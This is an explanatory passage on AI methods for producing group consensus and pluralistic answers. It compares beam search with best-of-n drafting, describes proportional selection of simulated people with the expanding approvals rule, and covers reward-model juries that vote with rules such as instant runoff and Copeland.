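A group that needs a single statement can look for the one that is best for its least satisfied member. Choosing the best token at each step doesn't always find that statement. Suppose Ann wants to lower the voting age, Ben is sceptical, and the tree of possible statements has two openings with two endings each.

| Text | Ann | Ben | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
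| "Views differ, …" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "Lower it …" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "Views differ, so lower it later" | 0.40 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.04 |
| "Views differ, so wait" | 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.08 |
| "Lower it for local elections only" | 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16 | **0.16** |
| "Lower it for all elections" | 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.02 |

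"Views differ" is the better opening for the less satisfied person, but neither of its endings suits both people. The best statement starts with words Ben dislikes and then adds a restriction he accepts.

*Beam search* keeps several unfinished texts. At each step, it extends each kept text by every proposed token, scores the results by the lowest utility, and keeps the best w. With w = 1 it would choose "Views differ" here, while with w = 2 it keeps both openings and finds the best statement. *Finite lookahead* examines every continuation up to d tokens long and adds the first token of the best one. In a large tree, either method can still discard an opening whose advantage appears only later, and Blair and Larson give no guarantee for single statements.

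The comparison of these methods used three questions from the Habermas Machine dataset and measured the *perplexity* of each statement under the least satisfied person's model. A perplexity of 4 means that the model gives the tokens a geometric mean probability of 1/4, so lower is better. The average perplexity was 2.87 for beam search with w = 4, 4.18 for finite lookahead, 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts, 9.67 for a prompted version of the Habermas Machine, and 15.69 for the original system's statements.

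This comparison favours the search methods, because they use the same model as the test and optimize nearly the same quantity it measures. The original Habermas Machine's statements also came from a different model, which may explain part of their poor score. In further experiments, the model Gemma wrote statements on five questions. Blair and Larson measured perplexity with both Gemma and a second model, Llama, and had GPT-4.1 rank the six statements from each person's point of view.

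| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Worst rank for any person, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 drafts | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search, w = 4 | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Beam search beats the best of ten drafts when measured by Gemma but is worse than the best of five when measured by Llama. Part of its advantage therefore seems to come from fitting the model that scored the text, which is the same problem as selecting for errors in predicted approval. Increasing w to 8 raised Gemma's perplexity to 12.56, and Blair and Larson suspect that scores for unfinished texts are a poor guide to finished ones. In both search methods, a language model also polishes the text at the end, and the search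 score doesn't cover those changes.

For now, generating 50 complete drafts and picking the best looks like the stronger method. No real people judged the new statements in these experiments.

### Choosing which simulated people to consult

In simulation-augmented generation, a chatbot consults simulated people before it answers a contentious question. If a user asks about mandatory military service, the chatbot might collect responses from ten simulated residents of the user's country and write an answer that reflects those responses. Kraiczy and colleagues study how to choose which people to simulate.

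Suppose each of n people has a reward r_i(o) for every response o, and a simulation writes one response for each person. The task is to select a slate Y of k responses. A group with at least ℓn/k members has a claim to ℓ of them. The slate satisfies *reward PJR+* (PJR is short for proportional justified representation) if, for every such group S and every response c that is not on the slate, at least ℓ responses o in Y satisfy

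$$\max_{i\in S} r_i(o)\ \ge\ \min_{i\in S} r_i(c).$$

So if c would give everyone in the group a reward of at least 0.7, the slate must contain ℓ responses that each give at least 0.7 to some member, possibly the same member each time.

BJR compares the slate with every text in the universe, while reward PJR+ compares it only with the simulated responses. If all the simulated responses are the same cautious paragraph, any slate satisfies reward PJR+.

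The *expanding approvals rule* finds such a slate. Everyone starts with a budget of 1, and each response costs n/k. The rule gradually lowers a threshold from the highest reward, and people approve every response whose reward to them is at least the threshold. As soon as a response's approvers have enough budget between them to cover its cost, the rule adds it to the slate and deducts the cost from their budgets. Here is an example with five people and two places, so each response costs 2.5.

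| Response written for | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Cal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Dee | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Eve | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

When the threshold reaches 0.8, Ann, Ben and Cal all approve Ann's response and have a combined budget of 3. The rule selects the response, and those who like it most pay first, so Ann and Ben pay 1 each and Cal pays 0.5. Cal, Dee and Eve now have exactly 2.5 left, so the next response can be selected only if all three approve it. Dee's response is the first they all approve, at a threshold of 0.5.

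To see why the slate satisfies reward PJR+, take a group of ℓn/k people who all get at least t from an unselected response c. At threshold t they all approve c, so if they still had n/k between them, they could buy it. They must therefore have spent more than (ℓ − 1)n/k, which means that they helped to pay for at least ℓ responses. Each of these gave at least t to a member who paid for it. (If the slate fills up before the threshold reaches t, the group has spent its whole budget and the same conclusion holds.)

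### From a population to a sample to k queries

Simulating everyone in a country for each question would be far too slow, so Kraiczy and colleagues reduce the work in two steps. As before, people and responses are vectors, and a person's reward for a response is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

They first simulate only a random sample of the population. The required size grows very slowly. In the earlier example, the sample of about 5,400 for 300 million people would only have to grow to about 6,100 for eight billion. (Their own example for eight billion people, with a slack of 3% in group size and a 5% chance of failure, gives roughly 9,000, but their formula gives about 16,000.)

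Sampling weakens the guarantee because a group's preferred response may belong to somebody outside the sample. Suppose everyone in a group is within an angle x of that response. The sample contains enough people who are also within x of it, and therefore within 2x of each other. Reward PJR+ in the sample ensures that some selected response is within 2x of one of these people, who may be 2x away from the group's members. The guarantee for the whole population is therefore a loose 4x.

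The second step avoids generating thousands of responses for each question. If the system has each person's preference vector for the question, it can run the expanding approvals rule on these vectors and generate only the k responses it needs. If the simulations are perfect, this selects the same people as generating every response first would.

When the simulations are imperfect, the guarantee also depends on the fidelity gap φ. If the system has to predict the vectors of the simulated responses, the guarantee depends on the prediction error η as well. The table compares the options using the values from the earlier example (x = 11.5°, φ = 10° and η = 5°).

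| What the system uses to choose | Responses generated | Angle guaranteed | Reward guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's true rewards for the responses | all n | x | 0.98 |
| People's preference vectors | k | x + φ + min(x, φ) | 0.85 |
| Vectors of the simulated responses | all n | x + 2φ | 0.85 |
| Predicted vectors of the simulated responses | k | x + 2φ + 4η | 0.62 |

These guarantees apply to the people in the sample. The theorem that extends a guarantee to the whole population requires the slate to satisfy reward PJR+ exactly in the sample, and a slate chosen from predictions may not. Applying the triangle inequality to both steps gives a combined bound of 4x + 3φ + 4η, which is not a published theorem. In the example, this bound is 96°, so the guaranteed reward is below zero.

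### Tests on political questions and personal advice

For political questions, Kraiczy and colleagues simulated 310 Americans who had discussed the 2024 campus protests on Remesh, a platform where participants write opinions and vote on other people's. They gave a small Llama model each person's demographic details, opinions and votes, and had it answer new questions on related topics. For personal advice, they used posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask whether they behaved badly, and a simulator trained on the forum's users.

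The rule's advantage over random selection and k-means clustering, mentioned earlier, held for every slate size from 3 to 10.

In one example, simulated people were asked whether pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors, and about 80% said yes. Under the axiom, a group needs 25% of the people to claim one of the four places, so the opponents had no claim. The rule selected four responses in favour, nearly all with the same condition about the fund's finances. K-means selected three in favour and one against, but failed the axiom because it left a dense cluster of supporters with too few similar responses. The k-means slate seems more useful for a chatbot that is meant to tell users about the range of opinion.

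The fidelity gap, which these tests set to zero, can be large. In the Reddit data, when a real user's verdict was "You're the Asshole", the simulator gave the opposite verdict in 87% of the pairs where both responses contained a verdict. Since φ is the largest gap for any person, errors like this could easily make the theoretical guarantee worthless. A slate can then represent the simulated users in perfect proportion and still leave out most of the criticism real users would have expressed.

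The guarantee also covers only the slate of k responses. The chatbot still has to combine them into one answer, and Kraiczy and colleagues leave that step to future work. The chatbot could receive nine responses from a majority and one from a minority, and write an answer that ignores the minority.

### Voting on responses before the user sees one

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) avoids this last step by selecting one complete response. A language model writes several different responses to a question, and a "jury" of reward models, each representing one person, ranks them. A voting rule then picks the one to show the user. All the reward models share a small set of basic reward functions, and each person has their own weights for these, so adding someone to the jury requires only a few comparisons to estimate their weights.

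Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices. She chose it because, like the Schulze rule, it is clone-proof, and language models tend to write clusters of similar responses.

The proof of concept uses artificial jurors. Freedman set each juror's weights for six moral concerns, such as care, equality and respect for authority, by hand to resemble views from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Claude Opus 5 wrote ten responses to each of three questions. In seven of the nine combinations of century and question, the response that single-century juries chose most often was the same under all four voting rules. For mixed juries, with ten members from each century, this was true of only one question. The table shows the mixed juries' most frequent choices and the share of 200 random juries that made them.

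| Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda count | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 16th-century favourite, 55% | 16th-century favourite, 67% | 20th-century favourite, 66% | 20th-century favourite, 66% |
| Marriage | 16th-century favourite, 47% | 16th-century favourite, 41% | 20th-century favourite, 70% | 20th-century favourite, 80% |
| Witchcraft | favourite of both, 63% | favourite of both, 88% | favourite of both, 93% | favourite of both, 81% |

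The 16th-century jurors agreed with each other far more than the other jurors did, so they probably concentrated their first choices on one response. This helps that response win under plurality and instant runoff, while Borda count and Copeland also take lower rankings into account. A cohesive third of the jury could decide the answer even though the Copeland winner had broader support. The experiment used three questions and invented preferences, so it can't show how often this would happen in practice, and Freedman says it is too small for general conclusions about voting rules.

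She also proves a bound on how far a jury can drift from the population as values change. If the population's values shift by at most 0.05 per period and the jury includes people recruited in the last five periods, outdated views add at most 0.1 to the distance between the jury and the population. Sampling and errors in the estimated weights add to that distance. The bound covers only the jury's makeup, not the welfare lost through the vote or through good responses that the model never wrote.
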